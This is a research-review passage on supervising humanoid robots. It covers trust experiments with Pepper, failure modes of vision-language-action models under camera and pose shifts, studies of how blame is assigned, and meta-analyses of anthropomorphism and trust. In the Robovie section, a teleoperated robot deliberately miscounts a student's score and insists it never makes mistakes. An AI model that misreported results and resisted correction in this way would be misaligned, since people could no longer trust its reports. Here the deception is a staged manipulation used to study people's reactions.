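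Each man talked and made decisions with Pepper in three sessions. He chose the most useful of three items for surviving on a desert island, and Pepper argued for one he had rejected. He also ranked five paintings and could change his ranking after hearing Pepper's criticism. In the first two sessions, Pepper made sense. In the third, it interrupted, made irrelevant remarks, asked him to repeat himself and defended its choices with illogical arguments.

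To measure trust, the researchers used questionnaires, counted how often each man changed a decision to match Pepper's suggestion, measured the hormone oxytocin in saliva, and recorded activity at the front of the brain with a forehead sensor.

The clearest result is that the errors cut Pepper's influence over the men's decisions by more than half and sharply reduced trust in both the animated and still versions. The errors always came last in these sessions, so tiredness or boredom could have contributed.

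The findings about the animated robot are more tentative. When it made errors, activity rose in two brain regions, one that people use to monitor broken expectations and one that they use to work out what others intend. The two regions also became more closely coordinated. Among the men who met the animated Pepper, closer coordination predicted more oxytocin, more oxytocin predicted less trust, and less trust predicted less influence. Krueger describes this analysis as exploratory. It included about 25 men, and further checks, including one that varied the order of the sessions, gave only "small, directionally consistent support".

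Oxytocin is best known for its role in bonding, so a rise during a robot's mistakes was unexpected. The researchers interpret it as a sign of vigilance. They think the men reacted to the animated robot as they would to a person who had broken a social rule, and to the still one as they would to a machine with a glitch. This fits the disappointed expectations account. But the evidence that animation made the errors more damaging is weaker than the university's headline implies. Ayaz, de Visser and colleagues (2026) state in *Why a friendlier robot loses your trust faster when It messes up* that errors reduced trust and influence whether or not the robot was expressive, and that the difference was in how people's brains handled the errors. They add that all the participants were young men and that the study used only one robot.

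Losing trust in the robot could make oversight better or worse. People who stop following illogical arguments are adjusting their trust well, but it does harm if they go on to reject sound advice. The main sessions ended with the errors, so they don't show how people would have treated a robot that had recovered. Pepper's errors were also ones that people often make, such as interrupting and arguing badly, so recognising them takes no knowledge of robotics. A robot that handles objects can fail in less familiar ways.

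### From camera images to movement

Many of today's robots run on a learned control model, a neural network that turns camera images and an instruction into movement. Engineers call the most common kind a vision-language-action model. It is trained mostly on recordings of people steering a robot through a task. Each recording pairs each moment's camera images with the movement the person made next, and training adjusts the network until its movements resemble the recorded ones.

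When the robot works, it repeats a short cycle:

1. Its cameras take pictures, usually one of the whole scene and often another from the wrist. The robot may also read the angles of its joints.
2. The network converts the pictures and the words of the instruction into lists of numbers and combines them.
3. It produces a short series of movements. Some models choose each movement from a fixed set of codes, much as a language model chooses words. Others start with random movements and refine them into a smooth path.
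4. The robot carries out some or all of that series, takes new pictures and starts again. In *RoboCasa-Shift*, a test of household tasks, it makes 16 steps between predictions.

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-PRO*, write the central step as

a_t ~ π_θ(· | o_t, l)

Here o_t is what the robot observes at time t, l is the instruction, and π_θ is the trained network. The network assigns a probability to each possible movement, and the robot samples its movement, a_t, from those probabilities. In this basic form, nothing separately checks that the bottle is on the table or that the last grasp worked. Such facts affect the robot's movement only if the network has learned in training to respond to them in the pictures. The formula also includes no memory of earlier attempts, so if a grasp fails and the scene looks the same afterwards, the robot will probably try much the same movement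 again.

### How a small change breaks a familiar task

Most of the evidence on how these models fail comes from LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks in which a robot arm moves household objects. Many models complete more than 95% of the tasks. But Zhou and colleagues point out that the test tasks differ from the training tasks only by barely visible changes in the objects' starting positions, so a model can score well by repeating what it has memorised.

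In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) created 10,030 variants of these tasks, changing one thing at a time. For example, they moved the camera, started the arm in a different pose, altered the lighting or rewrote the instruction. The table gives their results for two models from the time, followed by two results from October 2026. *RoboSeed* (2026) tested a model called ABot-M0 on the same variants. *ΔWAM* (2026) introduced a world action model, which also learns to predict how a scene will change.

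| Tasks completed (%) | Unchanged | Camera moved | Different starting pose | Different lighting | Reworded instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π₀ (2025) | 94.2 | 13.8 | 6.0 | 85.0 | 58.8 |
| OpenVLA-OFT (2025) | 97.1 | 56.4 | 31.9 | 88.7 | 79.5 |
| ABot-M0 (2026) | 96.8 | 65.7 | 60.8 | 94.9 | 83.9 |
| ΔWAM (2026) | 98.2 | 60.9 | 96.2 | 86.8 | 91.2 |

Moving the camera hurts performance so much because it changes where things appear in the picture. If a camera one metre from a bottle turns by 5 degrees, the bottle appears where an object about 9 cm to one side would have appeared before (1 m × tan 5° ≈ 0.087 m). A model that has learned to reach for a certain part of the picture will then miss the bottle. Fei and colleagues turned the camera by between 2 and 10 degrees, which corresponds to between 3 and 18 cm at that distance. They also made larger changes, moving the camera up to twice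 as far away or a long way round the scene, so the camera scores partly reflect changes that anyone in the room would notice.

A camera on the wrist helps because it moves with the hand and shows where the object is relative to the fingers. When the main camera moved, OpenVLA-OFT completed 56.4% of the tasks with a wrist camera, but a version without one completed 10.4%. The wrist camera also explains much of the models' tolerance of changes in lighting. When Fei and colleagues blacked out the main camera, three models with a wrist camera succeeded in 43% to 67% of attempts. But robots can come to depend heavily on the wrist camera. In *RoboLab*, Yang, Dagli and colleagues (2026) found that success in their simulated tasks was highly sensitive to it.

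The starting pose also matters, because an arm that starts further to the left needs a different movement to reach the same bottle, and the recordings may contain no example of it. *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* (2026) makes this point about models that describe movements in fixed room coordinates, where the same intention can require very different commands. An early error can also move the arm into positions that are even rarer in the training data, causing errors to build up.

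Rewriting the instruction often did little harm, largely because the models had learned to do what the scene suggested rather than follow the words. When Fei and colleagues gave OpenVLA-OFT no instruction at all, it performed about as well as before on one group of tasks. When they asked for the tomato sauce instead of the alphabet soup, in a scene that contained both, success fell almost to zero because the models tended to carry on with the original task.

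Training on more varied scenes solves part of the problem. After Fei and colleagues trained a version of OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 varied examples, its success rate with the camera moved rose from 55.6% to 92.8%, but its success rate from a different starting pose rose only from 21.7% to 30.3%. In *VersaCamVLA* (2026), unfamiliar camera positions lowered the success rate of the leading model π₀.₅ by 16 percentage points. They lowered the success rate of a model designed to work with different camera set-ups by less than one point.

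Each model has its own weak points. ΔWAM performs well from a new starting pose but badly when the camera is moved. The model in *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) lost less than two points when the lighting changed, but completed only 9.8% of tasks when the camera moved. *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (2026) tested six models and found that GR00T-N1.7, from a family of models that Nvidia developed for humanoids, succeeded in only 38.4% of tasks when the robot differed from the one in the standard test. A supervisor therefore can't learn a humanoid's weak points from its body. Two humanoids that look identical but run different software could fail under different conditions, and a software update could change a robot's weak points.

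### Real robots and chance failures

The same weaknesses show up outside simulation. *Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) reports tests of real robots with cameras in positions not seen in training. One model hung headphones on a stand in 5 of 30 attempts. An improved version did so in 14, and it closed a laptop lid, a larger target, in all 30. *LIBERO-VPro* (2026) tested two models over 200 physical trials in all. Both worked well in normal conditions but much worse under most kinds of camera fault. The faults included a missing view and two views that contradicted each other. A supervisor standing beside the robot might see nothing wrong, because the room looks normal to her and only the robot's camera view is faulty.

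Failures can also look random. *RoboCasa-Shift* (2026) ran 80 household episodes twice, once under normal conditions and once with a change. The robot succeeded in 59 episodes under normal conditions. With a moderate turn of the camera, 21 of those successes became failures and 6 failures became successes, so the turn clearly hurt performance. With the mildest lighting change, 7 successes became failures and 6 failures became successes, so the overall success rate hardly moved even though the outcome changed in 13 of the 80 episodes. A supervisor who has just watched the robot do a job properly can't assume it will succeed again when the light changes slightly.

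These figures will soon be out of date. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) tracks five robot benchmarks. The share of benchmark tasks that the best system completes at least 80% of the time rose from 25% to 43% in the three months to November 2026. Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots* describes 15 household challenges that the roboticist Benjie Holson expected to remain unsolved for years. The company Physical Intelligence completed 11 of them within months.

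### A robot that can add but can't do the laundry

The tasks that are hard for robots also differ from those that are hard for people. In Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), general-purpose language models controlled a simulated Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. The models wrote and ran code rather than using a control model trained on recorded movements. Each model practised a task five times, kept its notes and code, and then attempted the task in ten new scenes.

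The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts. Claude Fable 5.2 succeeded in 43 and GPT-6.2 Sol in 41. Astra succeeded in every attempt at playing a melody on a toy piano, adding a number on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart that arrived by conveyor, which accounted for 30 of its successes. But all the models together put only five dishes in the dishwasher rack in 90 attempts, and none got any laundry into the washing machine.

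Most adults would find doing laundry easier than using an abacus. A supervisor who judged the robot as she would a new colleague might therefore watch it solve a sum or play a checkmate, then leave it to do the laundry unsupervised. The students in Hong Kong made a similar inference about which landmarks a robot would know. Nobody has shown that a humanoid's owner would make this inference about household chores, but Artificial Analysis' results show how badly it could mislead her.

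Anthropic found that language models mostly failed when they had to drive a robot's joints themselves, but completed real tasks when they supervised a separately trained controller. The same humanoid could therefore be competent or nearly useless, depending on how engineers connect the model to it.

### A hand that closes on nothing

Zhou and colleagues describe a mistake that no attentive human worker would make. A simulated robot arm had learned to pick up a bottle of salad dressing and put it in a basket. When the researchers removed the bottle, the arm still reached for where the bottle usually stood and closed its gripper on air, and the rest of its path barely changed.

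A humanoid with the same kind of control model might be packing bottles at a bench when nobody has refilled the shelf. Its camera images of the bench, basket and shelf look much like thousands from its training, so the model produces the movement that usually followed such images. The arm reaches for the shelf at its normal speed, the fingers close, and the empty hand moves to the basket and opens before the robot turns back for the next bottle.

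A person would have stopped at the empty shelf, looked around and perhaps asked where the bottles were. If the supervisor relies on hesitation to spot trouble, she gets no warning, because the robot moves as smoothly when it grasps nothing as when it succeeds. Empty and successful grasps look the same to her, so her d′, the signal detection measure of how well she can tell them apart, is close to zero. Telling her to intervene sooner would only produce needless stops.

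She could do much better by watching the robot's hand and the basket instead. When the robot misses a bottle, its fingers close further than they could around one, the hand carries nothing to the basket, and the basket doesn't fill up. If she has a screen that shows the force on the fingers, the reading should stay near zero. The gap between the fingers is the earliest sign. The contents of the basket are the most convenient to check, but by the time she counts the bottles, the robot may have missed several.

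Other faults leave different signs. Zhou and colleagues produced the first four faults in the table. The last comes from RoboColiseum, a test of language models in simulation described in *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4*, an article on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻. Neither test involved supervisors, so the signs in the last column are inferences from what the robots did.

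| Change | What the robot did | What a supervisor could see |
|---|---|---|
| Tin of soup in the bottle's place | picked up the soup | the wrong object in the hand |
| Bottle moved well away from its usual place | reached for the old place | a reach that doesn't bend towards the bottle |
| Instruction replaced with "xxx" | fetched the dressing as usual | nothing odd, unless she can see the instruction |
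| Two familiar jobs joined in one instruction | replayed fragments of familiar movements | a job left half done |
| No record of earlier attempts | picked up a block, then kept repeating a failed placement | the same movement again, without adjustment |

A robot that picks up the wrong tin makes an understandable mistake, since a person in a hurry might do the same, but the cause is different. A worker who takes the soup by mistake will probably get the next tin right, whereas the robot may take whatever stands in that spot all day, so a supervisor who forgives the first error as a slip could see many more.

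### Does a human-like body hide these faults?

No published experiment appears to have tested whether people miss more of these faults when the robot looks human. The argument that they do depends on a chain of claims, some much better supported than others.

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Learned control models make mistakes that no person would | strong, mostly from simulated arms |
| A human-like design makes people think a robot works more as a person does | weak: a small correlation in Kopecka and Such, and the transparency ratings in Roesler |
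| People therefore expect more human mistakes from it | almost none |
| They therefore miss more of its non-human faults | none |

Roesler and Onnasch cite a study by Haring and colleagues (2013) in which people expected a robot with human-like eyes to see as a person does. Someone who believes this would be surprised to see a robot grasp at a missing bottle, but surprise doesn't stop her from noticing the mistake and may help her do so. The worry that a humanoid body worsens oversight is plausible mainly for faults that look normal unless she checks a particular detail, such as the gap between the robot's fingers. It is much less plausible for obvious faults, such as putting a pink brick among grey ones.

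The experiments with Honda's robot and the Panda arm don't show whether a humanoid body makes people oversee robots worse, because neither compared a humanoid with a plain machine. People may misread plain machines too. Kopecka and Such's participants explained most of the Toyota robot's actions in human terms, so they might misread an empty grasp by that robot almost as readily as one by a humanoid.

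Researchers could test this in simulation by giving a humanoid and a plain two-armed machine of the same height the same movements. Some would be correct, some would contain human slips, such as a bottle sliding out of the hand, and some would be empty grasps. If the worry is right, d′ should be lower with the humanoid for the empty grasps but not for the slips. Suppose people catch 80% of the faults in every case except the humanoid's empty grasps, where they catch 70%. For an 80% chance of detecting that pattern, people would need to judge about 540 faults in each of the four combinations of robot and fault, which short clips would make practical.

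## Surveys and scenario studies of blame

A supervisor may check a robot's work less if she expects people to blame the robot or its manufacturer for any fault she misses, and more if she expects them to blame her. A human-like body could then weaken oversight without making faults any harder to see, because the robot would look like something that can be blamed.

A simple calculation shows how this could work. Suppose the supervisor thinks there is a probability p that something is wrong. A needless stop costs her F, perhaps a complaint about lost time, and a missed fault costs her M, which is mostly blame. Stopping the robot is the better choice for her when

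p × M > (1 − p) × F, or p > F / (F + M)

If a missed fault is 19 times as bad for a supervisor as a needless stop, she should stop the robot whenever the chance of a fault is above 5%. If the robot takes half the blame, this ratio, M, falls to 9.5, and she should stop it only when the chance is above about 9.5%, which means a higher threshold c in signal detection terms.

The idea that supervisors respond to blame in this way is itself a hypothesis, with some support from research on automated aids in simulated flight. *Accountability and Automation Bias* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 2000) reported that people over-relied on an aid less when they had to account for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. But the study varied what people were accountable for and didn't test the effect of the machine's appearance. For a humanoid body to matter, it would also have to change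 whom the supervisor expects others to blame. There is some reason to doubt that it does, since students in the study by Hinds and colleagues felt less responsible when they worked with the human-like version of Chip but didn't blame it significantly more.

### The runaway train

Most research on blaming robots uses invented stories. *Sacrifice One For the Good of Many?* (Malle, Scheutz and colleagues, 2015) reports two online experiments with 316 people, using a story about a train that has lost its brakes in a coal mine. The four miners on board will die if it hits a wall, but a repairman, or in another version a repair robot, can switch it to a side track, where it will kill one miner instead.

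People more strongly expected the robot than the man to sacrifice the one miner, and they blamed the robot more for doing nothing. As *Moral Judgments of Human vs. AI Agents in Moral Dilemmas* (2023) summarises the pattern, people blamed the man considerably more for switching the train than for leaving it alone, but blamed the robot almost equally for both.

In *Which Robot Am I Thinking About?* (2016), Malle and his colleagues repeated the story with pictures of the agent, including a mechanical robot and a humanoid. The distinctive pattern of blame for robots appeared only when people saw the mechanical one. When they saw the humanoid, the way they divided blame between acting and not acting was closer to the pattern for a human.

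This is good evidence that a human shape can change blame, since the picture affected which choice people held against the robot. But the robot in the story has no supervisor, so the result doesn't show whether a humanoid draws blame away from its supervisor, which is what the worry about oversight depends on. A deliberate choice between deaths also has little in common with a robot hand failing to grasp an object.

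Later findings are only partly consistent. Komatsu, Malle and Scheutz (2021), in *Blaming the Reluctant Robot*, found that people in both Japan and the United States placed greater blame on robots that failed to intervene. Researchers at the University of Helsinki used similar dilemmas with a human, a plain robot and two robots that looked more human, iRobot and iClooney. According to Neuroscience News' *The Appearance of Robots Affects Our Perception of the Morality of Their Decisions*, people considered the humanoids' decisions less ethically sound than the same decisions by a human or a traditional-looking robot. If people judged humanoids as they judge humans, they should have rated the humanoids' decisions as highly as the human's. Some of the conflict may arise because disapproving of a decision isn't quite the same as blaming whoever made it.

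The result also depends on the scenario. Malle, Magar and Scheutz (2019), in *AI in the Sky*, asked about a drone strike that would prevent a terrorist attack but might kill a child. More than 80% of participants thought the agent should launch the missile, whether it was a human pilot or a machine. Yet *Low-rank human-like agents are trusted more and blamed less in human-autonomy teaming* recounts that participants blamed the pilot far more for cancelling the strike than for launching it, and blamed the machines about equally for either. In the coal mine scenario, people blamed the human more for acting than for not acting. Malle and colleagues think people judge the pilot and the machines differently because they see the pilot as part of a social structure that can justify his actions, and less readily see a machine that way.

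Even the wording of a study can reverse its finding. In *The impact of action descriptions on attribution of moral responsibility towards robots*, people rated a human as more responsible for harmful results than for good ones when the stories described the agent's state of mind. After the researchers removed those descriptions and clarified the question about responsibility, people saw more intention behind good results than bad ones, for both humans and humanoid robots. Researchers who write that a robot "decided" to ignore a worker may therefore get different answers from those who write that it drove past him.

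### Robovie keeps the prize

*Do People Hold a Humanoid Robot Morally Accountable for the Harm It Causes?* (Kahn, Kanda and colleagues, 2012) tested people's reactions to a real robot and a small real loss. Forty undergraduates each spent 15 minutes with Robovie, a wheeled humanoid that a hidden operator controlled. Robovie asked to shake hands, showed them a bonsai tree and then kept score in a scavenger hunt. A student who identified seven items in two minutes would win $20.

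The researchers had made the game so easy that everyone would find more than seven. Robovie told each student that they had found only five and would get no prize. It also stood by its count. Ackerman quotes it in *Study Shows That Humans Attribute Moral Accountability to Robots* as telling a student, "I'm sorry, but I never make mistakes like that."

In the 50-minute interviews that followed, 65% of the students held Robovie accountable to some degree. With only 40 students, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 50% to 78%. They held it less accountable than they would a person who had done the same thing, but more accountable than a vending machine that kept their change. Ackerman reports that half the students regarded Robovie as a piece of technology and half as something between a technology and a human, and that half thought it was conscious but only about 30% thought it had emotions.

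The interviews don't show how much of this was due to Robovie's body. Unlike a vending machine, Robovie had a head and arms, but it also made conversation, passed judgement on the students and insisted that it was right. A talking machine without a head or arms might have annoyed the students just as much if it had cheated them out of $20. In their *Coding Manual for the Study*, Kahn, Kanda and colleagues (2013) describe comparisons only with the person and the vending machine.

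The experiment shows that people can both blame a robot and monitor it well. A student had to notice that the count was wrong before she could hold Robovie accountable for it. Oversight could suffer earlier, if she expects the robot to take the blame and so doesn't count for herself.

### Looks or independence?

A robot's apparent autonomy has a clearer effect on blame than its looks do. Kim and Hinds (2006) varied how much autonomy a robot had and whether it explained its behaviour. People gave a more autonomous robot more of the credit and blame, and gave less to themselves and to the other participants. Explanations reduced the blame people placed on the other participants but not the blame they placed on the robot, and made more difference when the robot was more autonomous. Of these studies, this one comes closest to showing that people shift blame from themselves to a robot.

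Furlough, Stokes and Gillan (2019) gave 164 people stories in which a human and a robot failed at a task together, and asked them to divide the blame among the human, the robot and the surroundings. Participants gave a non-autonomous robot almost as little blame as the surroundings, and an autonomous one almost as much as the human. The researchers' university, NC State, went further in its press release, *Darn You, R2! When Do We Blame Robots?*, saying that people "usually blamed the robot" when the human was only monitoring it. Furlough and colleagues were more cautious in their abstract, reporting that humans generally received the most blame. A supervisor who relied on the press release might expect more protection from blame than she would get.

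People can blame a machine more for an accident simply because it is called an "autonomous robot". Dawtry and Callan (2023) described accidents in 24 settings in *Hazardous machinery*, including one in which a metal rod impales a car worker's shoulder while he is repairing a conveyor belt. The stories were the same except that some called the equipment an "autonomous robot" and others a "machine". On a seven-point scale, people blamed the robot 0.29 points more than the machine in the first study (145 people) and 0.35 points more in the second (143 people). They also rated the robot higher on agency, meaning abilities such as self-control and planning, and this difference statistically accounted for much of the extra blame. They credited neither with any real capacity to feel.

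These effects are small, and because the label changed both "autonomous" and "robot", we can't tell which word caused them. They are still larger than the difference in blame between Chip's two covers, although a story about a serious injury and a search for spare parts are very different tests. A single experiment that varied both looks and independence would give a much fairer comparison.

A human-like body might also increase blame indirectly, by making people think the robot has a human-like mind. Scimex's *We're more likely to blame AI for moral misdeeds if they seem human* (2024) describes research by Minjoo Joo in which people blamed an AI more when they thought its mind was more human-like. But Crowell and colleagues compared the NAO with the PeopleBot and found no sign that a human-like body made people see such a mind.

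Independence doesn't change every judgement about a robot. In *Effects of Perceived Robot Autonomy and Personal Differences on Trust in Human-Robot Interactions*, Fallahi, Holthaus and colleagues had people meet the humanoid Pepper in person and varied how autonomous it seemed. This affected how sincere participants found Pepper, but the researchers didn't measure blame.

### Does the supervisor escape?

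Blaming a robot more matters for oversight mainly if people then blame the supervisor less. Dawtry and Callan tested whether they do in two of their studies. In the first, participants also rated how much they blamed a manager who was responsible for employees' safety. They blamed the manager 0.03 points more when the accident involved a robot than when it involved a machine (95% confidence interval −0.08 to 0.15), so any reduction in the manager's blame was probably tiny.

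In the third study, 282 people read about an armed humanoid robot that shot a girl during a military raid, in circumstances the story left unclear. Some had read that the robot had advanced sensors and needed little human oversight, while others had read that it was more basic.

| Average blame (1–7) | Basic robot | Advanced robot |
|---|---|---|
| Robot | 2.95 | 3.53 |
| Officer who ordered its use | 5.03 | 5.02 |
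| Operator who deployed it | 4.90 | 4.73 |

The advanced robot received more blame (p = .005), but the officer and the operator received about as much as before. The result for the operator is less certain than the one for the manager. The 95% confidence interval for the change in the operator's blame, calculated from the published averages and spreads, runs from about −0.55 to 0.21 points, so she may have been blamed slightly less. All participants read about a humanoid, so the study can't show whether a human shape affects blame.

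Other researchers have found that people do shift blame from one party to another. Meier, Wylie and Laham (2025), in *Who's to Blame?*, ran three studies of humans and autonomous machines. People blamed whichever agent had broken a norm, human or machine, and in the third study, the more they blamed one agent, the less they blamed the other. McManus, Mesick and Rutchick, in *Distributing Blame Among Multiple Entities When Autonomous Technologies Cause Harm*, found that as drivers and soldiers became less involved in the harm, people shifted blame from them to others.

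These results may be compatible. Dawtry and Callan's manager had an explicit duty to keep workers safe, and blaming a robot more doesn't remove that duty. A car passenger who has handed over the driving has less of a duty. If this explains the difference, a supervisor is closer to the manager, because preventing harm is her job. *Guilty Artificial Minds* (Stuart and Kneer, 2021) discusses the worry that blaming machines will let owners, users and designers escape blame. Dawtry and Callan's figures give that worry little support for people with a defined safety role.

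The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish thinks the greater danger is that the supervisor gets too much of the blame. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), she argues that when a highly automated system fails, responsibility often falls on the nearest human, even one who had little control over it. She compares the human operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The operator can absorb the blame and so protect the technology's reputation. One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after its autopilot disconnected. Accounts of the accident concentrated on the pilots' errors, although automation had left pilots with less practice for such an emergency.

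Dawtry and Callan's participants always blamed humans substantially more than robots. This fits Elish's argument but doesn't establish that the blame was unfair, because the manager and the officer had real authority. To test her claim, researchers would have to vary how much the human could have done, for example by giving one operator a working stop button and ten seconds' warning and another operator neither. If people blamed both operators about equally, Elish would be right about public opinion.

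Her argument also complicates the idea that supervisors who expect blame will check more. Blame encourages checking only if checking helps them avoid it. Expecting blame for faults they can't see doesn't help them find those faults, so it can't raise their d′. It might instead lower their threshold, so that they protect themselves by stopping the robot whenever it does anything unfamiliar. They might also give up if they decide they'll be blamed whatever they do.

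### A robot in the wrong job

People's reactions to a human-like robot also depend on its job. In one online experiment, 104 participants watched video clips of football with a linesman pictured beside the pitch. The four linesmen were a human, a humanoid, a mechanical robot and a box labelled as AI, all in pictures taken from Malle and colleagues. Participants saw each linesman make four offside decisions, two of them wrong.

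Trust in the four linesmen did not differ significantly (p = .065), with median ratings between 4.3 and 4.5 on a seven-point scale. But people preferred the human to the humanoid (p = .001) and to the mechanical robot (p = .003), and had no preference between the two robots. About half chose the human as their favourite, and 29 chose the AI, one of them because it had no "needless human shape".

The researchers averaged trust across each linesman's four calls, one correct and one wrong of each type. Comparing trust in the correct calls with trust in the wrong ones would have been a better test, because it would have shown whether a humanoid's mistakes were harder to spot. The clips also differed between linesmen, so some may have had easier decisions than others.

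In *How context and design shape human-robot trust and attributions*, Biermann, Brauner and Ziefle (2020) surveyed 228 people in Germany using pictures of a human-like and a functional robot working either in a factory or in care. Neither the design nor the job alone had a significant effect on trust, but the combination did (p = .019). People trusted the functional robot in the factory most. The effect was small, explaining about 2% of the variation in trust.

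The participants also placed each robot between pairs of opposite adjectives. Lower numbers are more favourable.

| Average rating (0–5) | Factory, human-like | Factory, functional | Care, human-like | Care, functional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictable–unpredictable | 1.93 | 1.57 | 1.84 | 1.98 |
| Reliable–unreliable | 1.35 | 1.27 | 1.48 | 1.62 |
| Usable–inoperable | 1.64 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 1.64 |
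| Warm-hearted–cold-hearted | 3.12 | 3.49 | 2.02 | 3.48 |

In the factory, people rated the human-like robot as warmer but less predictable and less usable. In care, they rated it better on all four measures. If these impressions affected checking, the same humanoid might get more scrutiny on a production line than in a bedroom, where it could hurt someone frail. This is speculative, because Biermann and colleagues measured impressions of pictures, and the differences in predictability and reliability are small. But it is a reason not to assume that factory findings will hold in a home.

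### Imagined robots and real shifts

Participants in a scenario study are in a very different position from a supervisor on shift. They read that something has gone wrong, so they don't have to notice it. They don't spend hours watching while nothing happens, and they lose nothing if they misjudge. Biermann and colleagues suspect that their effects were so small partly because participants had no real interaction with a robot. Even the students who met Robovie spent only 15 minutes with it and had no responsibility for its work.

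People who read these scenarios are in a position much closer to that of the people who will judge the supervisor afterwards. A manager who reads an incident report, a juror or a newspaper reader also learns about the accident second-hand, already knows how it ended and may never have seen the robot. A written story is a reasonable way to predict how such people will distribute blame, as long as its wording resembles the reports they would read. An employer who writes that "the autonomous robot" dropped a crate may lead readers to blame the robot slightly more than one who writes that "the machine" did.

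A supervisor's checking depends on whom she expects others to blame for a fault, and she may be wrong about that. If she believes they will blame the humanoid, she could relax her checks, even though Dawtry and Callan's evidence suggests they will mostly blame her. Researchers could ask supervisors to predict who would get the blame for a staged fault, then count how many such faults they catch with a humanoid and with a plain machine.

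## What the pooled studies show

Most experiments on human-like robots are too small to support firm conclusions on their own, so researchers use meta-analysis to combine the results of many studies into one estimate. In all of the largest meta-analyses, people report more trust in machines with human-like features. The estimated size of the effect varies, and none of these analyses measures whether people catch fewer errors.

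### How a meta-analysis works

Researchers convert every result to a common scale, such as the effect size d, and then average the results, giving more weight to the more precise ones. If all the studies measure the same underlying effect, a study with 100 people per robot gets about ten times the weight of a study with ten.

Robot studies rarely measure the same effect, since one may compare talking robots in a classroom and another compare arms in a factory. To find out how much the results disagree, researchers calculate a number called Q. They square each result's distance from the average, divide it by the variance that chance alone would produce in a study of that size, and add up the answers. If the k studies differed only by chance, Q would be about k − 1. The measure I² is the share of Q above that level:

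I² = (Q − (k − 1)) / Q

*Virtually the Same or Realistically Different?* (Esterwood, Guan and colleagues, 2025) combined 11 results with a Q of 28.11. Its I², the share of variation between results that comes from real differences between the studies rather than chance, was therefore (28.11 − 10) / 28.11, or about 64%. By a common rule of thumb, also used in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to a Credible and Socially Present Robot* (Xu, Chen and You, 2023), an I² above 75% means considerable disagreement and one below 40% means that the studies largely agree.

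### More trust, but not reliably better work

*A meta-analysis on the effectiveness of anthropomorphism in human-robot interaction* (Roesler, Manzey and Onnasch, 2021) combined 187 effects from 78 studies with about 6,000 people, drawn from a search of more than 4,800 articles. The studies compared robots that were more or less human-like in how they looked, communicated, moved or were described. The last column of the table converts d into the chance that a random person who met the more human-like robot would score higher than a random person who met the less human-like one.

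| Outcome | d | Chance of a higher score |
|---|---|---|
| All outcomes together | 0.50 | 64% |
| Trust | 0.73 | 70% |
| Task performance | 0.26 (no consistent effect) | 57% |
| Perceived safety | 0.17 (no consistent effect) | 55% |

The trust estimate is imprecise. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.22 to 1.24, which corresponds to a chance of between 56% and 81%.

The studies also disagreed strongly, with an I² of 88%. If a typical study had 77 people in two equal groups, a rough calculation gives the true effects a standard deviation of about 0.6 around the average of 0.50. Human-like features would make things worse in about one setting in five. The real spread may be smaller, because in some experiments each person meets both robots, which makes the results more precise. Even so, a manufacturer can't assume that the average applies to its own robot.

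Disagreement this large also gives small studies more influence, because the usual pooling method adds the variation between studies to each study's own uncertainty. With the spread estimated above, a study of 200 people would get only about one and a half times the weight of a study of 20.

Roesler and colleagues did not treat error detection as a separate outcome. Their closest outcome is task performance, but it is a poor substitute because a person and a robot can finish a packing job quickly and still pack faulty parts.

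### Which features and which uses

In comparisons between groups of studies, human-like appearance alone improved how people perceived the robot, for example how likeable or intelligent they found it, but didn't reliably improve the other outcomes. This is the most relevant result for humanoids, because a head, torso and arms mainly affect a robot's appearance until it speaks or gestures. The overall d of 0.73 for trust also includes studies of voices, movements and descriptions, so it probably overstates the effect of a body.

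People's behaviour towards the robot improved only when the human-like feature served the task. TU Berlin's *Friend or Tool?* (2021), a press release about the analysis, gives the example of eye movements that show what the robot is processing. The experiments with Sawyer and Honda's robot fit this pattern, since the robots' eyes helped people by giving them information before the arm did.

The benefits were consistent in social uses, such as care and education, but not where people use robots as tools, as in industry and some services. Most paid supervision of humanoids would fall into the second group. A home robot is harder to classify because its owner may both talk to it as a companion and check its ironing.

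These comparisons are weaker evidence than the experiments they draw on because nobody randomly assigned the studies to social or industrial uses. Social robots usually talk more than industrial ones, so the difference between the two groups could come from conversation rather than the setting.

### Smaller estimates for appearance

Xu and colleagues found a much smaller effect on trust. They pooled 44 effects from 4,147 people, comparing more human-like or natural features with more machine-like ones. They used correlations (r), which the table converts to d, assuming groups of equal size.

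| Human-like feature | r with trust | Approximate d |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 0.22 | 0.45 |
| Movement | 0.20–0.31 | 0.41–0.65 |
| Face | 0.17–0.28 | 0.35–0.58 |
| Voice | 0.13 | 0.26 |
| Appearance | 0.10–0.12 | 0.20–0.24 |
| All features | 0.14–0.17 | 0.28–0.35 |

Xu and colleagues give ranges because some studies reported only that a result was "not significant". They counted these results as zero for the lower figure and dropped them for the higher one. Dropping them raised the estimate for movement by half.

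Unpublished results can distort an average in the same way. An experiment with 20 people per robot reaches statistical significance only if the observed d is at least about 0.64. If researchers mostly publish significant results, small experiments will make an effect look larger than it is. This might explain part of the gap between 0.73 and 0.3, but the two analyses also chose their studies differently. Xu and colleagues excluded industrial robots and included chatbots and virtual assistants. They also excluded studies that measured trust only through behaviour, such as how people divided resources, so their figures can't show whether people relied on the machines more.

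*The Impact of Anthropomorphism in Artificial Intelligence Agents on Human-Agent Trust* (Zhou, Zhao and Zhao, 2025) is the largest analysis. It combined 62 studies with 18,878 people and found a moderate positive correlation between human-like features and trust. The correlation was stronger for agents without a physical body than for robots, and stronger in remote studies than in face-to-face ones. Human-like appearance also mattered less in workplaces than elsewhere. All three differences suggest a weaker effect on trust for someone who works beside a humanoid.

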